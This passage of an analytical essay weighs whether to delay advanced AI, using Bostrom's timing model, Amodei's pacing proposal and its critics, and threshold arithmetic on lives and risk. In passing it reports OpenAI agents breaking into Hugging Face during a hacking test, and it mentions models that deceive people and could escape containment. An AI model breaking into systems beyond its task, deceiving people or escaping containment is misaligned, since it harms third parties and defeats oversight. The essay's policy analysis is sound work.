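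Growiec and Prettner find that only welfare without an upper limit overturns this result, and that even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. Jones's table suggests that much longer lives could overturn it too. Growiec and Prettner mainly recommend spending more on safety, which someone could support while opposing a delay.

### Superintelligence for people now alive

Bostrom objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares it with risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. He counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, and if AI cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching AI now rather than never therefore raises their life expectancy whenever

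(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everybody. This holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The average does not show that, at the 97% limit, nearly everyone would lose a normal life for a small chance of an enormously long one. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the limit would fall to 83%. People also care about things that a count of years leaves out, such as whether their children grow up.

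Bostrom's more useful model is about when to launch. It is possible to see how it works with a simpler version. Suppose that safety research removes a fraction k of the remaining risk each year, and that a fraction m of people die each year while they wait. Another year of waiting saves about kx of the population. It costs about m(1 − x), because those who die meanwhile miss out only if the launch would have gone well. The two are equal when

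x = m / (m + k)

If the death rate is constant and people have 40 years left to live on average, m is 2.5%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, people should wait about nine years, until the risk reaches 20%. If it halves each year, they should wait between three and four years, until it is about 5%. If it falls by only a fiftieth each year, waiting isn't worth it. Bostrom likewise finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and that the best delay is usually a few years at most unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

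The death rate makes a large difference. Only about 0.76% of people now die each year, because so many are young. At that rate, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 7%. However, the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

In many of the scenarios Bostrom models, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Giving less weight to distant years favours a longer pause, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life that AI could bring. But if AI would make life much better as well as longer, this discounting can favour earlier deployment.

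The result changes most if future people count. Bostrom had planned to analyse that case too, but he set the work aside and may never finish it, according to a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In "Astronomical Waste" he had advised people who count future generations to put safety first. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the new paper's case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

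Someone who considers only their own interests may also accept more danger than is good for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept more. If a safety technique made AI less dangerous, these developers might launch sooner, which could offset part of the safety gain.

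### The case for an extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a delay of roughly the length these models consider. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls on companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can catch up. He believes "an extra year or two" before AI systems reach critical levels of capability could, if researchers used it well, greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

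He gives two reasons for asking now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is that in July, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CzechCrunch's Czech news report *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, the agents carried out about 17,600 operations, and Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

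Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would be far short of an existential catastrophe. The incident is better evidence of what agents will try to do than of how many people they could kill.

He opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have had little to do with the time. He writes that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. This is a good argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, and it fits Bostrom's plan of pausing close to the end.

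Under the proposal, independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. CzechCrunch also reports that a model able to escape ordinary containment would need certification before work on it continued, and that Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that rivals can coordinate.

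### Objections to the slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in preserving the current ranking, which is a reason to want someone else to enforce the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as a model, are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

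Rivals are a bigger difficulty. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without creating the missing wider deliberation. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft.

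Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the time Amodei wants is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate.

If he is right that the work will take many years, a one-year delay could still be worthwhile. Suppose a reliable method for making AI safe is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years, and that launching without it ends in disaster half the time. Delaying the launch by a year then cuts the risk of disaster by 2.5 percentage points, even though the method probably won't arrive in that year.

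An agreement not to build superintelligence may also become easier to reach. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, reports that he thinks America and China could eventually make one. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but later they may be able to see it in what existing systems can do. Ord thinks an immediate deal on self-improving AI would be harder.

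Two further objections concern what happens during a delay. The first is that other dangers continue, including the engineered pandemics in Clancy's tournament, when AI might have helped to end them. The second is that people die of diseases that AI might have cured. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A delay of a year or two is a large part of that period.

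### From September to December 2026

The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay many of the benefits without much reducing the danger inside the laboratories.

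Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, Amodei welcomes two developments since then, an incident hotline between the United States and China and a White House accord that encourages steps similar to his first step. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

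Part 2 also proposes legislation, and its most specific limit on speed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland models the effect of applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027. He estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

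Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period. If kept up throughout, this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to the first stage of training a new model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but they suggest that the measures now on offer would add much less than a year of delay.

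Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that evaluators have not received quite the access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Dario Amodei does. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that every country joined, which would show how much his opposition to a pause depends on rivals.

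### What one year costs people now alive

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The world has roughly 8.2 billion people, so about 0.76% of them die each year. Suppose AI would succeed with probability p, and that success would eventually prevent a share f of those deaths. If AI arrives a year later, people lose one year of that protection. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

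p × f × 0.76 percentage points

If p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the threshold is 0.30 percentage points. A year's delay would then lead to about 25 million deaths, and cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.30 percentage points would prevent the same number on average.

Cures would not all arrive in the first year, but this hardly changes the calculation, because a delay moves the whole schedule back. A slowdown that affects only the most advanced models would lead to fewer deaths, since doctors and drug companies could keep using the existing ones, so f should cover only the deaths that people could not prevent without the delayed models. Even if AI were certain to succeed and prevented every death, the threshold would be at most 0.76 points.

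Counting lives treats the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child as equal losses. If we count years of life instead, and a typical cure adds 10 years while extinction takes an average of 40 from each person, the threshold is only about 0.08 points. If AI would cure ageing, the threshold rises back to about 0.30, because people who die during the delay would lose the same very long lives as people who die in a catastrophe.

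Whether a year can achieve this depends on the initial risk. Safety work has to remove about 3% of a 10% risk, but nearly a third of a 1% risk. The Indian Express reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while the company, in its August report, rated the risk that its models seriously misbehave as "low", up from "very low". At the researcher's estimate, a coordinated one-year delay looks worthwhile even for someone who cares only about people now alive, though at a much lower estimate it may not be.

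### Adding future people and other dangers

Extinction also prevents future lives, while a one-year delay to medicine mostly affects people alive during that year. If extinction would prevent F future lives for each person now living, and all lives count equally, the threshold falls to 0.30 / (1 + F).

Other dangers raise it again. Suppose something else, such as a war or pandemic, has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any year, and that successful AI would remove this danger. Waiting a year then adds 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08 points, no matter how many future people count.

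| Future people per living person | Threshold, no other danger | Threshold, with 0.1% a year of other danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 points | 0.38 points |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 12,500 | 0.00002 | 0.08 |

The last row corresponds to a population of today's size that lasts a million years, with 80-year lives. A longtermist can therefore almost ignore the deaths caused by delaying medical advances, but not the other dangers. If AI would not remove those dangers, the 0.08 drops out of the calculation. Assuming that every year before AI is uniquely dangerous, or that AI would fix everything, can decide the result without anyone noticing.

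### When a delay raises the risk

All these thresholds assume that a delay reduces the danger from AI. A delay could increase the danger if a less careful company or country took the lead, or if developers stockpiled chips during the slowdown and then moved even faster.

Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk by one percentage point if it works and raises it by one point if it backfires. For people now alive, getting medical advances later is as bad as 0.30 points of added risk, so the delay has to work at least 65% of the time to make up for it. For someone who counts a very long future and sees no other danger that AI would remove, the delay has to work only a little over 50% of the time.

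If the delay has less than a 50% chance of working, counting future people makes it look worse. At a 40% chance, it raises the risk by 0.2 points on average. That means about 16 million expected deaths among people alive today, on top of the 25 million who die because medical advances come later. With 100 future people for each person alive, the expected loss from the extra risk grows from 16 million lives to about 1.7 billion. A longtermist should therefore support a delay that rivals are likely to join and oppose one that would mostly let them take the lead.

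### The inputs that decide the verdict

| Input | Who disputes it | What would narrow the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at the present pace | Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small. Lifland thinks that will take many years | Evaluators' reports on whether dangerous behaviour becomes rarer as models improve |
| How much an extra year of safety work removes | Amodei expects a great deal from a year or two, and Lifland expects much less | Published goals for the extra time, and tests of whether methods that work on one model work on the next |
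| Whether the measures delay anything | Musk doubts that research will slow. Lifland estimates delays of days to months | Records of the computing power used for AI research, and the gap between internal and released models |
| Whether rivals slow down too | Amodei fears authoritarian states would get ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead allows more caution | Measurements of China's lag, and trials of ways to verify an agreement |
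| Deaths that AI would prevent | Bostrom considers both a cure for ageing and a gain of only 20 years. Jones compares halved deaths with no change | Trial results for treatments developed with AI, compared with those developed without it |
| Other dangers during the wait | Experts and superforecasters in Clancy's tournament | The outcomes of their shorter-term forecasts, and better records of laboratory accidents |
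| The value of much greater wealth | Jones gets opposite answers with γ at 1 and at 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* favours a limit on how much wealth can add | Studies of how much more people pay for safety as they get richer |
| How much future people count | Bostrom leaves them out of his timing model, and longtermists give them great weight | No measurement can settle this, so an assessor should show the result with and without them |
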